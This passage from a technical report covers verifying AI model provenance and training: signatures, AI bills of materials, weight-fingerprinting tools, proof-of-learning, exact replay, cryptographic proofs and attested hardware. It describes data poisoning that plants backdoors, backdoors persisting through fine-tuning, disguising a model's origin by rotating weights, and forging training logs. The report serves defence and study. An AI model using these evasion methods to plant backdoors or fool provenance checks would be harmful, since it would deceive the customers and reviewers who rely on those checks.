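However, "provenance" in the paper's advice covers less than a model's origin and history. A signature can confirm which publisher released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not which data the publisher used or whether the publisher made the model. A company could copy a rival's weights, sign them with its own key and pass the check that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend.

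The companies don't suggest that a signature makes behavioural testing unnecessary, and their follow-up is mostly about testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for finding weaknesses in a model, training it further to reduce them and measuring the effect. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also includes the companies' list of risks in a public safety ranking. These tools may help a reviewer with the second half of the advice.

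### When the publisher is dishonest or compromised

A signature is most useful when the publisher is honest and the threat comes from someone who handles the file later. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted by Help Net Security, points out that developers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data, and that nothing guarantees the integrity of their training process. Signing a model at publication solves neither problem.

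A signature makes the damage from a malicious model easier to trace. If a publisher discovers that its models from one week in March are malicious, customers can use the signed hashes to find every affected copy, including renamed ones. A publisher with a well-known signing identity will also find it hard to deny having released a harmful file. An anonymous adapter author has much less to lose and can open another account.

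CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible to detect tampering inside the publisher's organisation. If the training system signs the model when training ends and the release team signs it again at publication, the two signed statements should contain the same hashes, or a third should record what changed in between. If an insider altered the stored weights between the two signatures, the hashes would differ. This works only if the insider can't also sign with the training system's identity.

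CoSAI also wants publishers to sign statements about how they made the model, and distinguishes three kinds of claim. For Tarnbrook's adapter, they might read as follows:

- Integrity: the adapter has this hash.
- Provenance: the author made the adapter by running this training script on this base model and this dataset.
- Property: the adapter scored 91% on this customer-support test.

In each case, the signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, though the claim may still be false. CoSAI recommends that customers decide in advance whose claims they will accept, and trust a publisher less if one of its claims turns out to be untrue. This gives a large company a reason to be truthful, but customers get no warning before someone discovers the lie, and a stranger who expects to use an account only once has little reason to care about losing their trust.

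Signed claims about a model are harder to fake when they come from several independent parties. An outside laboratory could sign the test score and a hub could sign its scan result, so an attacker would have to deceive or compromise both. If the publisher runs the training, tests and signing on the same systems, an attacker may be able to fake all the claims with one intrusion.

Truthful claims can also help when the publisher is a victim. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a public dataset, and several developers unknowingly train on it. Their signed statements would be accurate, but their models might all have the resulting backdoor. Once someone finds the poisoned documents, anyone who kept the statements can look up which models used that dataset.

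Most of this was still a plan in 2025. The June specification had a section for extra information about the model but described support for it as coming later, and CoSAI wrote in September that provenance statements were planned for future releases of the signing tool. Researchers are working on ways to check such claims without relying on the publisher. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions statistical tests of whether two models share an origin and cryptographic proofs of training.

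CoSAI's scheme allows anyone, including a reviewer, to sign a claim about a model. Tarnbrook's reviewer could sign a statement with the GGUF file's hash, the date, the tests and their results. The company could then set its server to refuse any model file without such a statement from a reviewer it has chosen. This would stop an engineer from replacing the approved file with a newer download that nobody had examined.

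## Can a reviewer establish which models and data a model came from?

A reviewer who has a model's weights can usually identify the base model they came from, if that base is among the candidates for comparison. Nobody can recover a list of training datasets from the weights in the same way, so for data the reviewer relies almost entirely on what the supplier declares. A declaration can cover a model's whole history, but it may be incomplete or false. The reviewer can check it against the weights without relying on the supplier's honesty, but only for events that left a trace there.

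### Model cards and the base-model field

The usual place to declare a model's origins is its model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Publishers can also name the model's parent in a machine-readable field called `base_model`. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that this field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier survey of Hugging Face in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

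Some publishers name the parent in the card's text instead. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a search of the cards in 2,055 test cases with known parents and the machine-readable fields removed. The correct parent was among the models named in the text in 54.3% of cases, and was nearly always the first one. The figure for the whole hub may well be lower, because the benchmark includes only models whose parents someone had already documented.

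### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) records such information in a fixed format that software can read. A model card mainly describes what a model does and what it is for, while an AIBOM lists what went into it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its first guidance on what these records should contain. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in the other six countries published the guidance in collaboration with the European Commission. CISA released it under the title "Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Partners Release AI Software Bill of Materials Guidance* (2026). None of the guidance is mandatory. The French agency, ANSSI, expects the document to change as AI develops, according to its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*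 (2026).

The guidance has seven groups of elements: the record itself, the system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The models group has 13 elements, including name, producer, version, hash, licence and training methods. The datasets group has ten, including a hash and the data's provenance. A record's author who doesn't know a model's version, or can't access the file to compute its hash, should enter "unknown".

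The working group put lineage under "Model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations, rather than giving it a separate element. An author could therefore write two sentences about capabilities, leave out the base model, and still appear to have filled in the element. A buyer who cares about lineage should ask for it explicitly.

Two software inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI, according to Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft. CycloneDX treats a model as a component, much like a software package. sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that scores these inventories, gives a model the component type "machine-learning-model", puts its training methods in an attached model card, and lists each dataset as a separate component of type "data". SPDX 3.0 also has separate package types for models and datasets, and it records relationships between them,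 such as which dataset a model was trained on.

For Tarnbrook's assistant, a short and honest entry might look like this. The guidance doesn't include the last column, but a reviewer would want it.

| Element | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record's author and timing | Tarnbrook's security team, after the build | The team's signature |
| Model producer | Tarnbrook's engineer, who merged the adapter | The engineer's account |
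| Model hash | SHA-256 of the 5 GB GGUF file | Anyone with the file can recompute it |
| Lineage: base model | Open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, revision unknown | Weights can be compared with the developer's release |
| Lineage: adapter | Rank-16 adapter from an unrecognised hub account | Download log, if one survives |
| Conversion | Hosted service, software version unknown | None |
| Base model's training data | As the developer describes it | The developer's word |
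| Adapter's training data | Unknown | None |

Even with this many gaps, Tarnbrook can use the entry to see which facts to ask for before it accepts another adapter. Records for closed models often have even more gaps. Ngo notes that an outsider's record may contain only the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash.

### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's free generator, which collects a repository's public information and scores the resulting record out of 100, and the average score was 54.31.

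That average flatters the records. No model scored below 46.6, because the generator itself fills in several fields for every model, such as a serial number. The fields that depend on the publisher did much worse:

| Information | Records that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% (211 records) |

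On average, the records earned 19.5% of the available marks for model-card information. The generator may have caused some of the gaps, since it can miss facts that a publisher put in an unusual place. The scores also measure only whether a field has an entry, so naming the wrong dataset earns as much as naming the right one, and more than leaving the field blank.

### Recognising a relative from its weights

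Training usually starts from random weights. Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture and learn from similar text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model and changes most of them only slightly, so a reviewer can quite easily tell a fine-tuned copy from an independently trained model by comparing corresponding weights.

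The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool, modelDNA, that computes it from samples taken at the same positions in both models. In their test, a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file. A reviewer could use the same method to check the claimed base model of Tarnbrook's GGUF file, even though the file's hash can't match the developer's.

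Direct comparison fails if someone has changed the model's shape or reordered its parts, so the tools also check features that survive more kinds of change. They check the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Fine-tuning may shift these lists, but the distances and angles between them stay much the same. The tools also check the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model and contain so few weights that a tool can read them all.

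### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The networking company Cisco combined several of these features in an open-source program called the Model Provenance Kit. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes its two stages. The first compares the two models' configurations without loading any weights, and classifies a pair with identical architecture specifications as related. If the configurations don't settle the matter, the second stage computes five scores from the weights:

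- how the token embeddings are arranged relative to one another
- how the sizes of the embeddings are distributed
- the values in the normalisation layers
- how the overall strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the direct similarity of weights in a sample of corresponding layers

A weighted average of the five gives a score between 0 and 1, and the kit counts a pair as related at 0.70 or above. It also compares the tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common.

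The first stage's results call for some caution because many model families now use the same building blocks. Help Net Security notes that a configuration file is no evidence that anyone copied the weights. A reviewer should therefore ask for the weight-based score even when the first stage finds that two models are related.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The published precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6% imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy, and it separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the Llama design. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field.

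One false match in 56 is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 8%. That may be acceptable if the reviewer is checking one claimed base model. Searching Cisco's database of roughly 150 base models gives many more chances for a false match, so an unexpected match needs confirmation by another method.

In an even smaller test, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight candidates, and it raised no false alarms on 107 other pairs. The tool reports a match only if the estimated probability of one is at least 90%, and it labels the evidence inconclusive between 50% and 90%. Its developers chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation of copying worse than missing a related model.

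### Tests with an error guarantee

A score of 0.70 has no fixed meaning outside the models on which Cisco calibrated it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had started from independent random weights.

To calculate the p-value, a tester makes artificial copies of a model, for example by renumbering the hidden units inside a layer along with all their connections. A renumbered model computes exactly the same answers, and if training began with random weights, the new numbering was just as likely as the original. The tester compares model A with model B, and then with, say, 999 renumbered copies of B. If A and B are unrelated, the real B is no more likely than any copy to be the most similar to A, so the probability that it is more similar than every copy, which is the p-value, is 1 in 1,000.

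If the test's assumptions about architecture and training hold, its p-value is exact whatever data the models were trained on. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including those in which one model had undergone long fine-tuning.

The guarantee limits false matches but not misses, and it applies to one comparison at a time. If a reviewer compares a model with 150 unrelated ones and accepts any p-value below 1%, one or two false matches are likely. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.007%.

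The same researchers built a second test for models that have different architectures or that their publisher may have disguised. It matches up the models' internal activations and can also show which parts of two models are related. Its results behaved like p-values in their experiments, but there is no proof that they are exact p-values.

### When only the outputs are available

All of these methods need the weights. If a supplier offers a model only as an online service, the reviewer has to compare its answers with those of the suspected parent instead. A fine-tuned model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models, so the reviewer also needs unrelated control models to know how much agreement to expect by chance.

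*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces two sets of models for evaluating provenance tests. One contains 100 fine-tuned models, ten from each of ten base models. The other contains the 608 usable models among the 1,000 most popular small models on Hugging Face. The researchers identified some likely parents by looking for highly similar weights. This shortcut is reasonable, but a good score then partly measures agreement with weight comparison, so the benchmark can't show whether a test based on model outputs finds relationships that weight comparison would miss.

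Telling a model's parent from its other close relatives is harder than telling related models from unrelated ones. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which compares the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, uses a benchmark designed for this harder problem. The benchmark has 22 models with documented parents and 389 wrong pairings, which include pairings of a model with its siblings, grandparents and descendants. A reviewer who wants to know whether Tarnbrook's model came from a developer's original release or from somebody else's fine-tuned version needs a test that can distinguish between such close relatives.

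### Merging, distillation and disguise

People often combine two or more fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, which is different from merging an adapter into its base. The result has several parents, and a tool that looks for one may find only the closest. Bin Adil and Aamir show that software can often recover each parent's share. Suppose two weights are 0.10 and 0.20 in the first parent, 0.30 and −0.20 in the second, and 0.16 and 0.08 in the merged model. Both merged weights are 30% of the way from the first parent to the second, so the merge used 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Weights in real merges don't fit a single ratio this exactly, so their tool finds the proportions that best fit about half a million sampled weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The method works only if all the parents are among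 the candidates, and it can't handle merges that add or remove layers.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from its own random weights, none of its weights derive from the teacher's, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat the relationship as undetectable by any comparison of weights. The student may imitate its teacher closely enough for an output test to detect the link, but two models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same text. Cisco's test set did include distilled models. Some students start with part of the teacher's weights, which would explain how a weight comparison can sometimes identify them.

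A publisher can also try to hide a model's origin by reordering or rotating its internal dimensions, with matching changes elsewhere. This leaves the model's answers the same but ruins a direct comparison of weights. The singular values of its matrices don't change, so modelDNA stores some of them as well. A model with low direct similarity to a candidate but nearly identical singular values is suspicious, because honest training rarely produces that combination. Determined attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their fingerprint would survive a deliberate attack.

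| Change to the model | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning or quantization | Reliable in published tests | Often works, given good controls |
| Merging several models | Can recover the mix if all parents are known | May resemble more than one parent |
| Distillation into a fresh model | No trace | Possible hint, with other explanations |
| New vocabulary or far fewer layers | Caused errors in Cisco's test | Possible, but retraining may change the answers |
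| Reordered or rotated weights | Defeats direct comparison, not singular values | No effect, because the answers are the same |

### What shared ancestry leaves open

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so a score of 0.95 between models A and B is equally compatible with A being derived from B, B from A, or both from a third model. To establish which happened, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as dated uploads, checkpoints saved during training, or the developer's documentation. Release dates alone can mislead, because a company may publish a model long after training it.

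A high similarity score can support a claim that one model was derived from another, but it may not settle the dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how the spread of the attention weights varied across the layers of each model and found a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's published analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculation. Their own tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a given origin.

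A model's ancestry also reveals little about its training data. Two companies could fine-tune the same base model, one on medical records and the other on film scripts, and both fine-tuned models would match it. Two models trained on identical text from different random starting weights would correctly test as independent, because the tests compare weights, not data. A match shows that a model inherited whatever its ancestor had learned, but not what it learned in later training. Whether a developer could prove which data it used, without relying on trust, is a separate question.

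### A publisher's country and a model's origin

Governments and companies often sort models by the publisher's country. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, argues that this is a poor guide to where a model came from. Its example is Nemotron, a model family from the US company NVIDIA. Some Nemotron models are built on NVIDIA's own weights, some on Meta's Llama and many on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

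Cisco compared model weights to find each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL compared behaviour to find the 100 nearest in a catalogue of 1,159. The table gives the average share of Qwen models among those neighbours, with the range in brackets.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | By weights (Cisco) | By behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
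| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages fall in the expected order with both methods, so traces of the base model remain after NVIDIA's later training. But these averages would reveal little about any single model. In the comparison by weights, the models built on Qwen and those built on NVIDIA's own weights have the same range. In the comparison by behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. For all the Nemotron models together, Cisco's figure was 1.27 times the catalogue share, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.56, so it could be due to chance.

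The main evidence against using the publisher's country to judge a model's origin is NVIDIA's documentation, which names Qwen as the base of 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue. Classifying all 46 as American in origin would therefore be wrong about the weights of more than half. Chang and colleagues chose this family because its mixed ancestry was documented, so their paper shows that the publisher's country can give the wrong origin but doesn't measure how often this happens. Both companies also make lineage tools, so they have an interest in the question.

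Composer 2 is a similar case in a commercial product. Help Net Security reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built it partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese start-up. A customer's inventory might list only Cursor, leaving out Cursor's own training, Kimi's weights, and whatever data and models went into Kimi. If customers can reach Composer 2 only through Cursor's service, they have no weights to compare and must ask Cursor or rely on tests of the model's outputs.

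How much this matters depends on what the customer is worried about. A backdoor in Kimi's weights could have survived Cursor's training, since Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted behaviour persisted through later fine-tuning. A customer worried about a foreign company reading its source code should ask who runs the servers, because the maker of the original weights doesn't gain access to a copy that someone else hosts. For sanctions or legal jurisdiction, the publisher's country may be the right fact to check. Chang and colleagues accept this, and say that the evidence a rule requires depends on its purpose, but they don't recommend particular restrictions.

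### After someone finds a flaw

When someone discovers a flaw in a model, everyone who uses a descendant of it needs to know. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced where 16,977 Hugging Face models ended up after a public database had flagged them, by January 2026, for unsafe loading code, architectural backdoors or similar problems. They searched for the models' names in public code and followed the `base_model` field to find parent and child models.

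| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub repository | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Repositories that named them | 5,040 |
| Software packages from repositories that named them | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Hugging Face applications that used them | 1,239 |

One of the flagged models is distilbert-student, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and other people have fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Its alleged flaw is a pickle file that could run code when loaded. Only four of the 24 fine-tuned models have switched to safetensors, and most of the rest had never been scanned.

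These counts measure exposure and don't show that anyone was harmed. Scanners raise false alarms, as the pickle tests showed, and a model's name in a repository doesn't prove that anyone loads it. The study's most-referenced model is a Hugging Face test file that developers use mainly in automated checks. But the count of 419 descendants is probably too low, because it includes only models whose publishers declared a parent. If six in ten of the relevant publishers declared nothing, as in the hub-wide survey, the true number would be over 1,000.

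Whether a descendant inherits a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Unsafe loading code is a property of the file, so a descendant saved as safetensors doesn't carry it, but a backdoor in the weights can pass to descendants in any format. Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included code that verified a model's origin before loading it.

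Suppose the developer of Tarnbrook's base model announced that one revision contained a backdoor. If Tarnbrook's AIBOM listed the revision it used, Tarnbrook would know within minutes whether it was affected. Because the entry is "unknown", the reviewer would have to compare the GGUF file with every published revision, and if two of them differed only slightly, the rounding in the file might hide the difference. A warning about a poisoned dataset would be harder to act on, because no comparison of weights would reveal whether the adapter was trained on it, and Tarnbrook has no record of the adapter's training data.

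## Can a developer prove how a model was trained and which model is running?

A developer can prove how it trained a small language model if it prepares before training starts and accepts a much slower run. For most models, a reviewer can get only a signed statement or a log they can only partly check. Establishing which model is running is easier. Protected hardware can tie a reviewed file to a particular server, and a statistical comparison of answers can detect many substituted models.

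### Why reviewers rarely rebuild a model

A reviewer can check ordinary software by recompiling the source code and comparing the result with the published program. Checking a model this way would mean repeating its training. Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, has only 1.6 billion parameters, yet training it took 48 high-end GPUs 27.8 days, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The reviewer would also need the training data, which most developers keep confidential.

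Even with the data and the GPUs, the reviewer would probably end up with slightly different weights, because computers round the result of almost every calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so these differences grow, and the hash of the rebuilt model won't match the original's.

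Cost is less of an obstacle for adapters, since training one can cost only a few dollars. Tarnbrook's reviewer could afford to repeat the customer-support adapter's training several times, but lacks the author's data and training script.

Developers can offer four other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the developer records | What the verifier recomputes | Whom the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
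|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | Hashes of the code, data and finished model | Hashes, but no training | The operator of the training platform | A platform that produces such records |
| Training log | Checkpoints, data order and settings | A sample of the training steps | The developer, for every step outside the sample | Storage, and access to confidential data |
| Cryptographic proof | Sealed values for the data and weights, and a proof of each step | A short mathematical check | The assumptions behind the cryptography | Very slow proving |
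| Protected hardware | A report, signed by the chip, on the code it ran | Hashes, but no training | The chip's maker and the code in the report | Suitable hardware from the start |

### Signed build records

In 2023 Google proposed treating training as a software "build" and training data as a "dependency". Software projects already had a specification for recording builds, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Under SLSA, the platform that runs the build, rather than the programmer, writes and signs a record of everything that went in and what came out. For Tarnbrook's adapter, this record would contain the hashes of the training script, base model, dataset and finished adapter. CoSAI suggests computing a single root hash for all of a model's files, so that a build record can identify the whole model by one value.

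This is stronger than a signature on the finished files, which only identifies who signed them. It also lets a developer that discovers a flaw in its training software look up which models to retrain. But the verifier has to trust the platform, and an intruder who controls it can sign a false record. The hash of a dataset also doesn't show what the dataset contains.

Google's first tools were experimental and meant for smaller models. The existing build platforms it recommended, such as GitHub Actions, were suited only to training without GPUs or similar chips, which excludes nearly all language models. Google also acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

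### Training logs and spot checks

A training log lets a verifier repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the original scheme, in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples it used at each step, and hashes of those examples. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples up to the next checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Because of rounding, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights.

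A thief could claim that a stolen model's weights were a lucky random starting point for training, so Jia and colleagues test whether the first weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, they also ask for that model's log. For Tarnbrook's adapter, the author would need a log from the base model's developer.

Developers already save checkpoints, so the log adds little work, but a thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Qwen3-8B would fill about 16 terabytes.

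The value of a spot check depends on how many steps are false. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps and 10 of them are false, meaning that the recorded result doesn't follow from the recorded weights and data. A verifier who rechecks 50 steps at random has about a 40% chance of catching at least one false step (roughly 1 − 0.99^50). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 260 checks. If only one step is false, 50 checks have a 5% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes 950 checks.

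These figures apply only if the developer can't predict which steps the verifier will pick, so the developer has to hand over the log, or at least its hash, before the verifier chooses.

### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much computing as honest training. Another team soon published forgeries that needed less computing. Most of the original researchers replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They could not get one of the published attacks to work, and its inventors had not got it to work either. The other worked only if the attacker could choose how far apart the checkpoints were, but the verifier decides that.

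However, Fang and colleagues concede the larger point in the title of their reply. They found new attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources of the earlier ones. These attacks exploit the tolerance for rounding, which lets small discrepancies in a forgery pass. The original scheme also saved time by rechecking only the steps with the largest weight changes, so a forger could steer the verifier towards harmless steps. Choosing steps at random should fix this second weakness, but not the first. The researchers concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves.

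Choi and colleagues addressed a harder problem, in which a developer did train the model but lies about the data. Their method, proof-of-training-data, also requires the developer to derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so a forger can't tailor examples to push the weights in a chosen direction.

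The other check uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Each checkpoint should show this effect for the text logged immediately before it, which the verifier can test on 1% of the data. Together, the two checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any steps the verifier decides to retrain.

In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, these checks exposed logs that joined two separate runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed data that the developer had left out of training. Secretly added data was harder to find, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of text they don't have. When the researchers added 5% computer code to the data for one training segment, the memory test didn't detect it. However, the weights had changed unusually far in that segment, and retraining the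 segment confirmed the discrepancy.

Choi and colleagues state that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data doesn't exist in advance, although many chat models go through such a stage. The verifier must see the developer's data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a proof-of-learning scheme that resists attackers as an unsolved problem.

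### Exact replay

If two machines produced identical results, the verifier would not have to tolerate differences that a forger could exploit. Gensyn trained Open-1B to be reproducible in this way. Its RepOps library adds numbers in the same order, rounds them the same way and draws the same random numbers on every kind of chip. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

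Gensyn published the dataset, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor with an ordinary computer can replay a step of the cluster's work and check that every bit matches.

Donaghy and colleagues report that training was 5.2 times slower than with well-optimised standard software on the full cluster, and 6.8 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine. Partly for this reason, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with OLMo's 31.9. *Verde* (2025), an earlier paper that introduced RepOps, reports an overhead of only about 60% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU. The newer figures are probably a better guide, because they come from a complete training set-up and are measured against a faster baseline.

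*Verde* also describes a way to avoid checking every step. Several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one step, then to one operation within it, and recomputes only that operation. The method requires at least one honest party, and someone has to pay for a second training run.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the extra work to the auditor. The developer trains on NVIDIA GPUs as usual, and the auditor uses software that reproduces the GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The software succeeded in every test, across three generations of GPU and three number formats. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but to replay training exactly, the auditor also has to reproduce everything else, including how a cluster combines results from many GPUs.

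According to Donaghy and colleagues, the run's final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared, but this holds only once somebody has checked every step. No single auditor can replay all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn wants many people to share the work. If each of them picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover the whole run, so assigning the steps would be much quicker.

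### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove a training run, the developer first publishes commitments, which are sealed values that fix the data and starting weights without disclosing them. The developer then produces a proof for each training step. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system called Kaizen that combines these proofs into a single compact one. The verifier can check it without the data or powerful hardware, and a forger would have to break the cryptography to fake it.

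The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters, and 0.13 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, even though the image network is about 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Other published times are much shorter. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size, but the 2025 survey puts the same system at tens of seconds. These figures are hard to compare because the systems handle different networks and don't all prove the same things.

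Proving is again more manageable for adapters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per training step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter. If Tarnbrook's adapter had been trained for 1,000 steps at rank 16, the proof would have taken just under nine hours. A laptop can check the final proof in about a fifth of a second. These are the developers' own measurements, and proving time would also depend on the base model.

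To avoid the computation needed to prove each training step, Liang and colleagues prove the finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer seals the finished weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The researchers calculated these totals by adding the times of operations they measured separately on synthetic numbers.

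Despite the "PoT" (proof of training) in its name, the method doesn't show which data or procedure produced the weights. The paper warns against reading the result as a guarantee of provenance. The method would be useful against a false test score on a model card.

### Protected hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The chip hashes the software as it starts, then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a report containing that hash. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program someone has reviewed.

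For training, the reviewed program could hash its data at the start and the weights at the end, and put both values into the report. This creates a build record that doesn't depend on the platform operator's honesty, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat any training steps. The verifier does have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has found a way to extract the key. The developer also has to use the hardware from the first training step, because the chip can only attest to computation that ran on it.

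### Correct steps on poisoned data

At best, all four methods can confirm that the developer applied a declared procedure to declared data. If 250 of the documents are poisoned, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an honest developer will train on them, and every recomputed step will match even though the training produced a backdoor.

Someone would have to find the poison in the data itself. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents from public collections, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than 600 years. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit doesn't remove biases from a model but lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. That is true in principle, but only if the auditor can recognise those biases in the data.

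Exact replay does offer new protection against data that the developer hides. An added document changes the weights, so the step that used it will no longer match when replayed. But an attacker might need to falsify only one step. In the main phase of Open-1B's training, each step processed about 4.7 million tokens, enough room for 250 documents of ordinary length. An auditor who replayed 50 random steps would have a 0.06% chance of picking the falsified one. Whether a backdoor planted in a single step would survive the rest of the training is a separate question.

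A verified list of the training data lets customers check whether it included documents that are later found to be poisoned. A signed statement about the data allows the same check but requires customers to trust the developer.

### Linking a reviewed file to a running server

Suppose Tarnbrook moves its assistant to a hosting company. The reviewer has approved one GGUF file, and Tarnbrook wants to know that the host is running it. With protected hardware, the check could work like this:

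1. The reviewer records the hashes of the GGUF file and of the server program.
2. The host starts the server program in the protected area, and the chip hashes the program.
3. The server program hashes the model file before loading it and adds the result to the chip's report, together with a new public key.
4. Tarnbrook sends a random number, and the chip includes it in the signed report, so the host can't reuse an old one.
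5. Tarnbrook checks the signature and both hashes, then sends customers' questions only over a connection secured with that public key.

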